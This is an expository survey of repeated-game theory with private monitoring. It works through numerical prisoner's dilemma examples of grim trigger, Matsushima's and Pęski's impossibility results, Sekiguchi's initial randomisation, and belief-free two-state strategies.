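Renault and Tomala (2011) write in *General properties of long-run supergames* that sequential equilibria are much harder to study without public monitoring, and they knew of no general description of them. The working-paper version of their *Repeated Proximity Games* extends its theorem to sequential equilibrium, so Benso is not quite right that the earlier work on networks did not impose sequential rationality. Benso aims to combine sequential rationality with discounting.

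### At most one deviator in each period

Laclau and Benso both keep their proofs manageable by specifying what players do only after histories in which at most one player deviated in each period, though the deviator may differ across periods. A player believes that such a history has occurred whenever his observations are compatible with one.

The player's exact beliefs within this set of histories do not matter, because he expects to be punished if he deviates in his action, and he expects that lying will either change nothing or get him punished too. Laclau and Benso conclude that the construction satisfies any definition of PBE.

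The restriction on beliefs is still a choice that need not follow from the idea that mistakes are rare. Suppose Carol sees something that could result from two mistakes in the same period or from three mistakes in successive periods. If each mistake has probability ε, the first explanation has a probability of about ε² and the second about ε³. At ε = 0.01, the first is a hundred times more likely, yet the restriction requires Carol to believe the second. Sequential equilibrium allows such a belief only if some set of mistake rates produces it.

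The remaining histories are those in which two or more players must have deviated at once. Laclau writes that strategies and beliefs there can be completed "in any arbitrary fashion", since play after such histories is irrelevant. Play there does not affect equilibrium payoffs, because no player can reach one of these histories by deviating alone. But a PBE requires sequential rationality at every private history, so the completed strategies must also be best replies, given beliefs about who has seen what.

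Laclau and colleagues say that suitable beliefs and actions can be constructed for their game. Laclau has the players switch to an equilibrium of the one-period game if the public announcements could not have come from single deviations. Everyone hears the announcements, so all players switch together and none gains by not switching. This rule doesn't cover a player who has private evidence of two deviators that the announcements do not reveal.

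Under Benso's strategies, any player who discovers a multiple deviation plays the action that is best in the one-period game and sends empty messages from then on. In the ring of five, suppose the players play a prisoner's dilemma and Bob and Eve defect in the same period. Ann sees both defect. Carol sees only Bob and Dan sees only Eve, so each believes there was a single deviator and starts to report it. If Ann expects this, defecting forever may not be her best reply, because Bob and Eve would see her defect and could report her.

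Weak PBE avoids this problem by allowing Ann to believe that Carol and Dan defected as well. In that case every player has seen a multiple deviation and will defect from now on, so she should too. Stricter definitions exclude this belief, because Ann can't infer anything about Carol and Dan from what Bob and Eve did. Benso's completion therefore depends on which definition we use.

A more general approach would be to fix play after the histories that the proofs cover and look for an equilibrium in play after all other histories. With discounting and finitely many actions and messages, standard arguments should guarantee that such an equilibrium exists. But Benso's keys can be any number between 0 and 1, so his players have infinitely many messages, and those arguments do not apply directly.

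### Deviators who act together

Two players who plan a deviation together can defeat the protocol. In the ring of five, Bob and Eve could falsely report that Ann defected. Bob repeats the report to Carol, and Eve repeats it to Dan. Ann hears both and sends out their keys as proof, but her messages can travel only through Bob or Eve, and neither passes them on. Carol and Dan then accept the report and punish Ann, and Bob and Eve collect the bonus for punishing her.

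PBE does not rule out joint deviations, since it considers only unilateral ones. Benso conjectures that his approach could cope with k deviators in each period if the network were 2k-connected, meaning that at least 2k players would have to be removed to disconnect it. With two deviators, each player would need at least four neighbours, so in a group of five everyone would have to be linked to everyone else. He leaves open how to define an equilibrium against coalitions and whether their members would share what they know.

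## Why grim trigger fails with private signals

The players on a network could trust what they observed directly. With noisy private signals, grim trigger fails at the first bad signal.

Ann and Bob play the standard prisoner's dilemma repeatedly with discount factor δ = 0.9. Each receives a private signal of the other's action. Each signal is wrong with probability ε = 0.05, and the errors are independent. Both plan to cooperate until they see a bad signal and then defect forever.

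### A bad signal in the first period

Suppose Ann's first signal is bad. She is sure that Bob cooperated, so she attributes the signal to error. She still believes there is a 95 per cent chance that he saw a good signal and will cooperate in period 2.

Let X be her average payoff from defecting for ever while Bob is still cooperating. She gets 2 now, and Bob misses her defection with probability 0.05, which puts her in the same position again:

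X = 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 0.05 × X, so X ≈ 0.209.

If Bob has already started to punish, she gets 0. Punishing is therefore worth 0.95 × 0.209 ≈ 0.20 to her.

Now suppose that she ignores this one signal and carries on with grim trigger as though it had been good. Let Y be her payoff if Bob is still cooperating too, and Z her payoff if he is already punishing:

Z = 0.1 × (−1) + 0.9 × 0.05 × Z, so Z ≈ −0.105;

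Y = 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (0.9025Y + 0.0475X + 0.0475Z), so Y ≈ 0.556.

The weights in the second equation are the probabilities that both players see good signals, that only Ann sees a bad one and that only Bob does. If both see bad signals, both defect from then on and get 0. Ignoring the signal yields 0.95 × 0.556 − 0.05 × 0.105 ≈ 0.52, more than two and a half times the payoff from punishing.

Ann's bad signal occurs on the equilibrium path, in one game out of twenty, so her plan for it affects her payoff from the whole game. That payoff rises from 0.556 to 0.571 if she decides in advance to ignore a bad first signal. The two plans are therefore not a Nash equilibrium, and we can reject them without a theory of beliefs after surprises. Mailath and Morris (2005) make the same point in *Coordination Failure in Repeated Games with Almost-Public Monitoring* about grim trigger under this pattern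 of signals, which much of the literature has used. Once Ann ignores her first signal, Bob can defect in period 1 without consequences.

Better signals make the problem worse:

| Probability of error ε | Probability that Bob is still cooperating | Ann's payoff if she punishes | Ann's payoff if she ignores the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.52 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.20 | 0.85 |
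| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.20 | 0.98 |

The less likely an error is, the surer Ann is after a bad signal that Bob is still cooperating, and the more she would lose by ending the relationship. Yet with no error at all, grim trigger is an equilibrium for every δ of at least 1/2. This discontinuity arises because an equilibrium strategy gives a deviation by Bob probability zero. Ann therefore attributes a bad signal to an error even if the chance of one is only one in a million, and she concludes that Bob defected only if errors are impossible.

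### Later signals

From period 2 on, a bad signal does carry some information, because Bob may by then have seen a bad signal himself and begun to punish. Bhaskar and Obara (2000), in *Belief-Based Equilibria in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma with Private Monitoring*, work out how a player's beliefs change. Let μ be the probability that Ann gives to Bob's still cooperating at the start of a period, and suppose that she cooperates in it. By Bayes' rule, the probability becomes

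- 0.9025μ / (0.95μ + 0.05(1 − μ)) after a good signal;
- 0.0475μ / (0.05μ + 0.95(1 − μ)) after a bad one.

At μ = 1 both formulas give 0.95, so Ann learns nothing from the first signal. In period 2, μ is 0.95, and a bad signal lowers it to 0.475. It is then equally likely that Bob cooperated and Ann's signal was wrong, or that he saw a bad signal in period 1 and defected.

Even then she should not punish. Continuing with grim trigger is better than defecting forever when μ(Y − X) > (1 − μ)(−Z), which here means μ > 0.23. At μ = 0.475, continuing is worth 0.21 and defecting 0.10. If she sees a third bad signal, in period 3, μ drops to 0.04 and she should defect.

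A less patient player would have a higher threshold, but no δ makes Ann do what grim trigger asks. For her to punish after a bad first signal, the threshold must be at least 0.95. For her to keep cooperating through a long run of good signals, it can be at most about 0.947, because by the first formula her belief falls towards that value. The same conflict arises with independent errors of any size. The belief after a bad first signal is 1 − ε, while the belief after a long run of good signals approaches (1 − 3ε + ε²)/(1 − 2ε), which is always slightly lower. Bhaskar and Obara conclude that pure grim trigger cannot be an equilibrium with independent or negatively correlated signals.

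Grim trigger can be an equilibrium if the errors tend to coincide. Suppose each signal is still wrong 5 per cent of the time, but when one player's signal is wrong, the other's is also wrong 90 per cent of the time. After a bad first signal, Ann still knows that Bob cooperated, but she now thinks it 90 per cent likely that he also saw a bad signal and is about to defect. The probability that he will cooperate is therefore 0.1, below her threshold of about 0.18, so she punishes. Grim trigger is then an equilibrium at δ = 0.9.

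### Matsushima's theorem

Grim trigger is an unforgiving strategy, and one might expect a milder one to do better. In *On the theory of repeated games with private information* (1991), Matsushima shows that with independent signals the difficulty goes far beyond grim trigger. Wolitzky (2024), in *Topics in Repeated Games*, states the result in a general form with five assumptions:

1. The stage game has only one Nash equilibrium, and in it nobody randomises.
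2. The signals have full support.
3. The signals are conditionally independent.
4. The players use pure strategies.
5. The strategies satisfy independence of irrelevant information: if two private histories give a player the same beliefs about the others' histories, he plays the same way after both.

The only Nash equilibrium of the repeated game that meets these conditions is to play the stage-game equilibrium in every period. Ann and Bob therefore defect in every period, for every δ below 1.

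The proof is by induction. Since strategies are pure, Ann knows what Bob does in period 1 whatever signal she receives. By conditional independence, her signal also tells her nothing about Bob's signal, so her beliefs about his history are the same after every signal. By the fifth assumption, she then continues in the same way whatever she saw, and so does Bob.

It follows that Ann's action in period 1 has no effect on Bob's later play. With full support, any signal Bob might see after she deviates is one he might also have seen if she had not, and he responds to all such signals alike. Ann therefore takes the action that is best for her in period 1. Bob does the same, so they play the stage-game equilibrium in that period.

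In period 2, neither player's action depends on what happened in period 1, so each again knows in advance what the other will do. The same argument applies to the signals of period 2, then period 3, and so on.

Independence of irrelevant information restricts only players who are indifferent between two continuations, by forbidding them to choose between the two on the basis of a meaningless signal. If a player has a single best continuation, the condition holds automatically, since the same beliefs lead to the same best reply. Sekiguchi (2000), in *On the Role of Mixed Strategies in Repeated Games*, summarises the theorem as saying that pure-strategy equilibria in general consist of stage-game equilibria, and that any positive result must use mixed strategies. This is slightly too strong, because a player with a pure strategy can also choose between equally good continuations according to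 his signal, and only the fifth assumption rules this out. Matsushima's abstract is more careful and refers to the only "reasonable" pure-strategy equilibrium.

Cavounidis and colleagues reach a similar conclusion without the fourth and fifth assumptions, again for strategies that remain an equilibrium at every high δ. Before the first period in which a player randomises or uses his private history, everyone's play is predictable, so by conditional independence the players' histories are independent of each other. This player must therefore be indifferent between the continuations he might choose. If he is indifferent at every high δ, those continuations must also give him the same payoff in the current period. In the prisoner's dilemma they never do, because defecting always yields 1 more. So nobody ever randomises or responds to a signal, and both players always defect.

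Their result fails in games where a player can be indifferent between actions within a single period. In one of their examples, two players each choose hawk or dove. Two doves get 4 each and two hawks get 0, while a hawk who meets a dove gets 5 and the dove gets 1. Signals are independent and right 90 per cent of the time. In odd periods both play dove. In even periods a player who saw "hawk" plays hawk, and one who saw "dove" plays hawk with probability 4/9. If nobody has deviated, each player then faces a hawk with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 4/9 = 1/2. Hawk and dove are then equally good for him, so he is willing to act on his signal.

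A player who deviates to hawk in an odd period gains 1, but he meets a hawk in the next period with probability 17/18 and expects only 7/6 there instead of 5/2. Deviating does not pay if 4 + 2.5δ ≥ 5 + (7/6)δ, that is, if δ ≥ 3/4. (Cavounidis and colleagues print 18/23, which does not follow from their own figures.)

### Signals that are almost public

At the opposite extreme from independent errors, the players see nearly the same thing. A two-period game from Xu (2025), in *ECON 6110, Microeconomic Theory III Section 9*, shows how much this difference matters. In period 1, Ann and Bob play the standard prisoner's dilemma. In period 2, they each choose G or B, and get, say, 3 each if both choose G, 1 each if both choose B, and 0 each if they choose differently. Both choosing G and both choosing B are equilibria of the second game, so the players can in principle reward cooperation with G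 and punish defection with B.

Suppose their signals are independent and wrong 5 per cent of the time, and each plans to choose G after a good signal and B after a bad one. If Ann sees a bad signal, she expects Bob to choose G with probability 0.95. Her expected payoff is then 2.85 from G and 0.05 from B, so she ignores the signal. If instead both see the same signal, which is good with probability 0.95 when both cooperate and 0.05 otherwise, a bad signal tells her that Bob will choose B, so she chooses B as well. Defecting in period 1 gains her 1 but lowers her expected payoff in period 2 from 2.9 to 1.1, so the threat deters her.

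This still holds if there is a small chance that the players see different signals, because Ann strictly prefers to match Bob's choice and will do so if she is nearly certain of it. In an infinitely repeated game, however, small chances of disagreement can build up. Mailath and Morris (2006) ask which equilibria of a game with a public signal survive when the signal is only almost public. Each player translates his private signal into one of the possible public signals. Monitoring is almost public if the translated signals nearly always agree and if each player, whatever he has seen, is nearly certain that the others' signals translate into the same public signal as his.

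Mailath and Morris (2002) prove that a perfect public equilibrium survives when monitoring is private but close enough to public, provided the equilibrium is strict and has bounded recall. Strict means that every player loses something by deviating, and bounded recall means that play depends only on the last L signals for some fixed L. Under these conditions, Ann can be nearly sure that Bob has seen the same last L signals as she has, and so will play as she expects. Because she strictly prefers to follow the equilibrium, being nearly sure is enough to keep her following it. Disagreement about older signals doesn't affect what either of them does.

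Grim trigger lacks bounded recall, since one bad signal in the distant past still determines play today. Suppose that the public signal is good with probability 0.9 if both players cooperate, 0.5 if one defects and 0.2 if both defect. At δ = 0.9, grim trigger is a strict equilibrium when the signal is public. Now suppose that the signal is only almost public, and that Ann sees a bad signal and thinks there is one chance in a thousand that Bob saw a good one. She starts to defect, and then sees a long run of good signals.

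Each good signal is 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 times as likely if Bob is cooperating as if he is defecting. After eight of them, the probability that he is still cooperating has risen from about 1 in 1,000 to about 60 per cent. With these numbers she does better to cooperate once that probability passes 53 per cent, so she stops punishing. If the initial chance of disagreement were one in a million, the same thing would happen after sixteen good signals. Such runs are very rare, but they occur with positive probability on the path of play, so grim trigger is not a Nash equilibrium however close to public the monitoring is.

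Ann's belief drifts the other way if a good signal is more likely when both defect than when only one does. Her good signals then strengthen her belief that Bob is punishing too, and with only two possible signals grim trigger is still an equilibrium. But Mailath and Morris show that this result depends on how coarse the signals are. If Ann can distinguish two kinds of good signal, and one kind is more likely when Bob cooperates, a run of that kind misleads her as before.

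Mailath and Morris's general theorem covers strict equilibria that a player can carry out by tracking a finite number of states, and in which an early signal can affect play indefinitely. If private signals are varied enough, none of these remains an equilibrium after even the slightest departure from public monitoring. Mailath and Morris add that, in some versions of the prisoner's dilemma, requiring bounded recall greatly reduces the payoffs that players can reach in symmetric equilibria. But a later paper, *Folk Theorems with Bounded Recall*, gives general results that also yield a folk theorem when monitoring is both almost perfect and almost public.

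### Agreeing nearly always is not enough

The second part of the definition, that each player is nearly certain of the others' signals whatever he has seen, is essential. When Sugaya and Takahashi (2010), in *Coordination Failure in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, drop it and require only that the players' translated signals nearly always agree, even a strategy that depends only on the previous period can fail.

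Suppose Ann and Bob each defect for one period after a bad signal, then choose again based on the next signal. The signal is good with probability 0.9 if both cooperate and 0.3 otherwise. With a public signal and δ = 0.9, this strategy is a strict equilibrium of the standard prisoner's dilemma. Now suppose that each player reads an underlying number, such as a market price, with a small private error, and treats a reading above a cutoff as good and one below it as bad. If each reading lies within 0.015 of a number that varies over a range of length 1, Ann and Bob classify the signal differently in only 1 per cent of periods.

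But suppose Ann's reading falls just above the cutoff. She thinks Bob's is about equally likely to be above or below it, so she expects him to cooperate with probability about one half. In average payoff terms, cooperating means a loss of 0.1 now and an expected gain of only about 0.06 later, so she prefers to defect even though her signal is good. Moving the cutoff slightly does not help, since a player just above the new one would be in the same position.

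For two players and two public signals with full support, Sugaya and Takahashi prove that no perfect public equilibrium meeting a regularity condition survives all such perturbations. The condition mainly excludes equilibria in which the players are indifferent.

### When players sort their memories into finitely many classes

The failure at the cutoff is one case of a more general problem. A player who sorts many possible signals into a few classes has to treat some very similar signals differently. In *An anti-folk theorem for finite past equilibria in repeated games*, Pęski (2012) uses this to prove an impossibility result under three assumptions. First, there are infinitely many signals, and they are connected, meaning that no player can divide his signals into two groups that lead to clearly different beliefs. Second, strategies have a finite past, meaning that in each period a player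 sorts his history into finitely many classes and his later play depends only on the class. Third, small random shocks alter each player's payoffs in every period, independently of everything else.

In every Nash equilibrium that satisfies these conditions, the players play an equilibrium of the one-period game in each period. This holds for any discount factor, even if players randomise.

Suppose that Ann's signal in period 1 determines whether she plays C or D in period 2, and that her action after each signal is the same whether a shock adds 0.01 or 0.02 to her payoff from C. Since the signals are connected, two of them lead to almost identical beliefs even though she plays C after the first and D after the second. After the second signal, she plays D even with a shock of 0.02, so D must be worth at least 0.02 more than C before the shock. After the first, she plays C even with a shock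 of only 0.01, so D can be worth at most 0.01 more. This is a contradiction, because almost identical beliefs make the advantage of D almost the same. Her signal therefore cannot affect her action.

Pęski's theorem and Matsushima's cover different cases. Conditionally independent signals are typically not connected, because a player's own action changes his beliefs about the other player's signal, whatever his own signal is. Public signals aren't connected either. But connected signals can be arbitrarily close to either kind, in the sense that the overall probabilities nearly match.

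The finite-past assumption still allows the number of classes to grow from period to period, and grim trigger needs only two. All three assumptions are necessary, because some games have equilibria in which players respond to the past if there are finitely many signals, unlimited memory or no payoff shocks. Pęski also gives an approximate version for finite sets of signals, which applies when players never use more than K classes. If the signals are nearly connected, play in each period is close to an equilibrium of the one-period game, and it is closer when K is smaller. In this setting, more detailed signals can reduce cooperation because they fill the gaps between beliefs that a simple strategy relies on.

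### Two ways out

Wolitzky describes two ways around Matsushima's theorem, each of which drops one of its assumptions. The first is to make bad signals informative. If Bob chose his strategy at random and so might have defected in period 1, Ann's bad signal is evidence about which strategy he chose, and she has a reason to act on it. The second is to make Ann indifferent between cooperating and defecting whatever Bob has seen. She then loses nothing by basing her action on her signal, even if she is sure the signal was an error.

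## Randomising at the start so that bad signals mean something

In *Efficiency in repeated prisoner's dilemma with private monitoring*, Sekiguchi (1997) makes bad signals informative by having each player privately randomise, before play begins, between grim trigger and permanent defection. This gave the first proof that players can come close to full cooperation when they discount the future, see only noisy private signals and cannot talk. Bhaskar and Obara extended the result and wrote out the equilibrium in full.

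### Making both players indifferent

Suppose Ann and Bob play the standard prisoner's dilemma with δ = 0.55, and each signal is wrong with probability ε = 0.01, independently of the other. As before, X is Ann's payoff from defecting for ever against grim trigger, Z her payoff from grim trigger against permanent defection, and Y her payoff if both play grim trigger. Then

X = 0.45 × 2 + 0.55 × 0.01X, so X ≈ 0.905;

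Z = 0.45 × (−1) + 0.55 × 0.01Z, so Z ≈ −0.452;

Y = 0.45 × 1 + 0.55 × (0.9801Y + 0.0099X + 0.0099Z), so Y ≈ 0.982.

If both defect for ever, she gets 0. Let μ be the probability that Bob plays grim trigger. Ann is indifferent when

0.982μ − 0.452(1 − μ) = 0.905μ,

which gives μ ≈ 0.855. In general, the indifference point in this game is

μ* = (1 − δ(1 − ε)²) / (δ(1 − 2ε)).

So each player chooses grim trigger at the start with probability 0.855 and permanent defection with probability 0.145. Each player's mixture makes the other indifferent between the two strategies. Each player's average payoff is 0.774.

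The number 0.855 is also Ann's threshold in any later period, because Bob is again either cooperating under grim trigger or defecting for good. She prefers grim trigger if she thinks it more than 85.5 per cent likely that he is still cooperating, and permanent defection if she thinks it less likely.

### What each signal does to Ann's belief

Suppose Ann cooperates in period 1 and sees a bad signal. Either Bob cooperated and her signal was wrong, which has probability 0.855 × 0.01 ≈ 0.009, or he defected and it was right, which has probability 0.145 × 0.99 ≈ 0.144. She is therefore 94 per cent sure that he defected. Even if he cooperated, there is a 1 per cent chance that he misread her action and will punish her, so she believes he will cooperate in period 2 with probability 0.056.

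A bad signal is less conclusive after a long run of good ones. The run has raised Ann's belief that Bob is cooperating to about 0.990, the highest it can go because Bob may always have misread her last action. The bad signal then has two likely explanations: Ann's signal is wrong now, or Bob's was wrong one period ago and he is now punishing her. Each requires a single error, so they are about equally likely. Allowing for a possible new error by Bob, her belief falls to 0.492.

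| Ann's situation | Belief that Bob will cooperate | Payoff from grim trigger | Payoff from defecting for ever | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before period 1 | 0.855 | 0.774 | 0.774 | randomises |
| Good signal in period 1 | 0.988 | 0.965 | 0.894 | cooperates |
| Long run of good signals | 0.990 | 0.967 | 0.896 | cooperates |
| Bad signal in period 1 | 0.056 | −0.373 | 0.050 | defects |
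| Good signal, then a bad one | 0.456 | 0.201 | 0.413 | defects |
| Long run of good signals, then a bad one | 0.492 | 0.254 | 0.446 | defects |

If Bob was still cooperating when Ann defected, he will have noticed with probability 0.99. Whatever Ann sees, she therefore believes he will cooperate next with probability at most 0.01, so she keeps defecting.

Obara (1999) points out in *The Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Private Monitoring* that the players need the initial randomisation only for the signal in period 1. From period 2 on, signal errors leave each player unsure whether the other is still cooperating.

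### Checking every other plan

The table compares only two plans, and Ann has many others. She might cooperate once more to keep Bob from punishing and then exploit him, or defect once and return to cooperation. To rule these out, Bhaskar and Obara make a player's action depend only on her belief, so that the strategy covers every history, including those after her own deviations. Ann cooperates if her belief is above 0.855, defects if it is below, and randomises as in period 1 if it is exactly 0.855. Checking single deviations is then enough.

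If her belief is above 0.855 and she defects once, her belief drops to 0.01 or less, so the strategy has her defect from then on. The deviation is therefore the same as permanent defection, which is worse than grim trigger at her initial belief.

Suppose her belief μ is below 0.855 and she cooperates once. A bad signal leaves her belief below one half, and she defects. A good signal may lift it above 0.855, in which case she is in effect playing grim trigger, which is worse than defecting at this belief. If the good signal leaves her belief below 0.855, she defects for good. Compared with defecting at once, this lowers her payoff by 0.45 today. It also raises the chance that she can still exploit Bob tomorrow by 0.98μ, which is worth 0.55 × 0.98μ × 0.905 ≈ 0.488μ. The gain exceeds the loss only if μ is above 0.92, so this deviation does not raise her payoff either.

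No single deviation is profitable at any belief, and the strategies therefore form a sequential equilibrium.

The strategies prescribe some surprising behaviour after mistakes. Suppose Ann sees a bad signal in period 1 and should defect, but cooperates by accident and then sees a good signal. Her belief rises from 0.056 to 0.845, just below the threshold for cooperating, so she should defect. If she accidentally cooperates again and sees another good signal, her belief reaches 0.988 and she should go back to cooperating. Bob can ignore this because he gives such mistakes probability zero. Sekiguchi's original proof avoided these cases by constructing only a Nash equilibrium and using full support to obtain a sequential equilibrium with the same outcome.

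### Why the players must be fairly impatient

The equilibrium works only if the threshold lies between the beliefs 0.492 and 0.990. If it were higher, Ann would stop cooperating even after good signals, and if it were lower, she would forgive a late bad signal. The threshold falls as δ rises, because the future benefits of cooperation count for more.

| δ | Probability of starting with grim trigger | Average payoff | Equilibrium? |
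|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | none works | – | No, defecting is always better |
| 0.52 | 0.962 | 0.929 | Yes |
| 0.55 | 0.855 | 0.774 | Yes |
| 0.60 | 0.701 | 0.564 | Yes |
| 0.65 | 0.570 | 0.401 | Yes |
| 0.70 | 0.458 | – | No, players ignore late bad signals |

At ε = 0.01 the construction works for δ between about 0.513 and 0.683. As the errors vanish, this range approaches the one Obara gives, which runs from 1/2 to 2/3 in the standard game.

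Payoffs are high only near the bottom of the range, where nearly everyone starts with grim trigger. That requires a threshold close to 1, so beliefs must be able to rise even closer to 1 after good signals. Beliefs cannot rise above roughly 1 − ε, so the signals have to be accurate. The best payoff this mixture can approach is about 0.84 at ε = 0.05, 0.97 at ε = 0.01 and 0.997 at ε = 0.001.

More patient players can imitate less patient ones by using a public random number to restart the game occasionally, much as in Ellison's amnesty. At each restart, each player privately chooses again between the two strategies. At δ = 0.9, restarting with probability 0.42 each period makes the future count as though δ were 0.52, and each player gets a payoff of 0.929.

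Without a public random number, the players can use the interleaving that Ellison introduced for random matching. At δ = 0.9 they can use four, five or six separate games, because 0.9⁴, 0.9⁵ and 0.9⁶ all lie in the required range. Six games give the highest payoff, 0.87. At δ = 0.99, sixty-six games give 0.96. Interleaving fails at δ = 0.7, because one game leaves the players too patient and two, with 0.7² = 0.49, leave them too impatient. When δ is close enough to 1, interleaving works because the powers of δ are close enough together that at least one lies in the range.

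### How much this proves

The theorem establishes near-efficiency in the prisoner's dilemma. For any payoff below 1, some symmetric sequential equilibrium gives each player more than that payoff if the error rate is low enough and the players are sufficiently patient. If they have a public random number, δ need only exceed the grim-trigger threshold. The original 1997 proof also restricted the stage-game payoffs. Sekiguchi later explained that the proof had been "a bit sloppy" about best replies at intermediate beliefs, and that Bhaskar and Obara's more careful treatment made the restriction unnecessary.

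This differs from a folk theorem because the accuracy of the signals must improve as the target payoff rises. Fudenberg and Maskin could fix the game and vary only δ. Here, if ε stays at 0.01, the mixture's payoff cannot exceed 0.97, however patient the players are.

Bhaskar and Obara reach unequal payoffs in some prisoner's dilemmas. For Ann to get nearly 1.5 and Bob nearly 0 in the standard game, Ann defects in every period of an opening phase, while Bob cooperates with probability close to 1. A public random number ends the phase with probability about (1 − δ)/δ each period. Ann then plays grim trigger if her last signal was good and defects forever if it was bad. Cooperating lowers Bob's payoff by 1 today but earns him about 1 in every later period if the phase then ends, so this ending probability leaves him indifferent between cooperating and defecting.

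Bhaskar and Obara approximate every feasible payoff above the minmax level by combining such equilibria with the symmetric one and with permanent defection. When errors are independent, their result requires the gain from defecting against a cooperator to be at least as large as the loss from cooperating against a defector, and in the standard game both are 1. If the loss is larger, Bob will cooperate in the opening phase only at values of δ for which the later trigger mixture no longer has a threshold near 1, so they require errors that tend to coincide. In all cases the signals must be nearly perfect and the players need a public random number.

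The same idea can work in larger groups. Suppose three players have been cooperating and Ann sees a bad signal about Bob. She may have misread Bob, or Bob may have misread Ann or Carol one period earlier and begun to defect. If these errors are equally likely, the probability that someone has begun to defect is at least 2/3. With n players it is at least (n − 1)/n, so Ann has less reason to worry that defecting will provoke people who are still cooperating. Obara therefore has each player defect after seeing a single bad signal about anyone.

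In Sekiguchi's barter example, each trader in a ring receives goods from the next and privately observes their quality. If one trader cheats, the victim retaliates against his own customer, and the punishment passes round the ring until it reaches the cheat. With three traders and the standard payoffs, this takes two periods, so the method requires δ² to exceed 1/2, or δ above about 0.71.

### Beliefs about beliefs

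Wolitzky calls constructions of this kind delicate and hard to generalise. They work because Bob is always either cooperating under grim trigger or defecting for good, so a single number sums up all Ann needs to know. If Bob's strategy could continue in k different ways, she would need k − 1 numbers, and a strategy that uses all his information may continue differently after every history.

Bob's best action also depends on what he believes about Ann's future play, which depends in turn on what she believes about him. To predict his action, Ann needs to know how likely he is to hold each possible belief. In the example, she only has to know whether Bob's belief is above or below 0.855. Without such a cutoff, each player has more beliefs to consider in each new period.

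Phelan and Skrzypacz (2012), in *Beliefs and Private Monitoring*, avoid this by fixing the strategies first and then testing whether they form an equilibrium. If the strategies have a finite number of states, they need to check only the most extreme beliefs that Ann can hold about Bob's state in each of her own states.

Their main example is a partnership whose venture has a good outcome with probability 0.9 if both partners cooperate, 0.55 if one does and 0.3 if neither does. Each partner privately sees the outcome, with an independent 2.5 per cent chance of error. Seeing a good outcome is worth 1, cooperating costs 0.4, and the discount factor δ is 0.9. Both partners use a form of tit-for-tat, cooperating after seeing a good outcome and defecting after seeing a bad one. In a 2008 draft, Phelan and Skrzypacz wrote that for any particular version of this game "no one knows" whether tit-for-tat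 is an equilibrium.

Their test starts by letting Ann hold any belief from 0 to 1 that Bob is in his cooperating state. They update the most extreme beliefs by Bayes' rule for each action she could take and each outcome she could see. They then sort the updated beliefs by the state her strategy puts her in.

| | Belief when Ann should cooperate | Belief when Ann should defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Start** | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
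| **After one round** | 0.921 to 0.972 | 0.035 to 0.203 |
| **After two rounds** | 0.923 to 0.972 | 0.036 to 0.189 |

These figures stay the same to three decimal places in further rounds. Cooperating is optimal when Ann's belief is at least 0.704. Both ranges lie on the correct side of this threshold, so tit-for-tat passes the test. The test also covers her behaviour after her own deviations, because the updating includes actions she was not supposed to take.

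If the error rises to 4 per cent, tit-for-tat fails. The threshold for cooperating rises to about 0.918, but Ann's belief can be as low as 0.883 when she is supposed to resume cooperation after a run of bad outcomes. No choice of starting states helps, because the failure comes from long-run beliefs.

In other cases, whether the strategy works depends on how play begins. Suppose the error is again 2.5 per cent but cooperating costs only 0.357. Ann is now willing to defect only if her belief is below about 0.196. Her long-run beliefs in the defecting state are at most 0.189, so the strategy can work. But if both partners are certain to begin by cooperating, a bad first outcome leaves her belief at 0.203, and she prefers not to punish. Sekiguchi solved this problem with initial randomisation.

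A random device that privately tells each partner how to begin can introduce a similar doubt. Suppose it tells both to cooperate with probability 0.8, both to defect with probability 0.14, and only one to cooperate with probability 0.06, split equally between the two. A partner told to cooperate is then 96.4 per cent sure that the other was too. After a bad outcome, her confidence falls to 18.5 per cent, low enough for her to punish. Without such a device, tit-for-tat is a sequential equilibrium at this lower cost only if both partners start by defecting, which is the worst way to begin.

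Phelan and Skrzypacz also apply the test to two firms that share five customers and start a price war when one of them sells to all or none. A war lasting at least one period can support collusion even if the total number of customers differs from five in up to 4 per cent of periods, provided that pricing at zero means selling at a loss and the firms' starting states are suitably random. If production is free, one period of zero profit is too mild a punishment, so wars must last at least two periods. When each customer picks the cheaper firm with probability 0.9, this works only if the total differs from five in fewer than four periods in ten million. With longer wars, each firm must also know how far into the war its rival is. After deviating, a firm in its second period of war may think its rival is as likely as not to have already returned to the high price, and it then prefers to raise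 its own.

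## Punishment that leaves the other player indifferent

Sekiguchi's players punish because a bad signal persuades them that the other is probably defecting. Piccione's *The Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Imperfect Private Monitoring* and Ely and Välimäki's *A Robust Folk Theorem for the Prisoner's Dilemma*, both published in the *Journal of Economic Theory* in 2002, construct equilibria that don't require this belief. Both get around Matsushima's theorem by having each player react to signals in a way that keeps the other indifferent between cooperating and defecting. Olszewski (2007), in *A Simple Exposition of Belief-Free Equilibria in Repeated Games*, credits Piccione with first using the idea and Ely and Välimäki with a much simpler construction.

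### The two-state strategy

Ann and Bob play the standard prisoner's dilemma, and each signal is wrong with probability ε. Bob is always in one of two states. In the Good state he cooperates, and after a bad signal he moves to the Bad state with probability p. In the Bad state he defects, and after a good signal he moves to the Good state with probability q. Otherwise his state doesn't change. Ann plays the same strategy, and neither knows the other's state.

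Let V_G be Ann's average payoff from now on when Bob is in the Good state, and V_B her payoff when he is in the Bad state. She is indifferent if each value comes out the same whether she cooperates or defects today. When Bob is in the Good state, this requires

V_G = (1 − δ) × 1 + δ[V_G − εp(V_G − V_B)] if she cooperates;

V_G = (1 − δ) × 2 + δ[V_G − (1 − ε)p(V_G − V_B)] if she defects.

When he is in the Bad state, it requires

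V_B = (1 − δ) × (−1) + δ[V_B + (1 − ε)q(V_G − V_B)] if she cooperates;

V_B = (1 − δ) × 0 + δ[V_B + εq(V_G − V_B)] if she defects.

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives δ(1 − 2ε)p(V_G − V_B) = 1 − δ. The other pair gives the same equation with q in place of p, so p = q. Putting this back into the equations gives

V_G = 1 − ε/(1 − 2ε), V_B = ε/(1 − 2ε), p = q = (1 − δ)/(δ(1 − 4ε)).

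With no errors, V_G is 1, V_B is 0, and p and q are both (1 − δ)/δ. At δ = 1/2 both probabilities are 1 and the strategy is tit-for-tat, which is credible under perfect monitoring only at that value of δ. The probabilities of retaliating and forgiving are lower when players are more patient.

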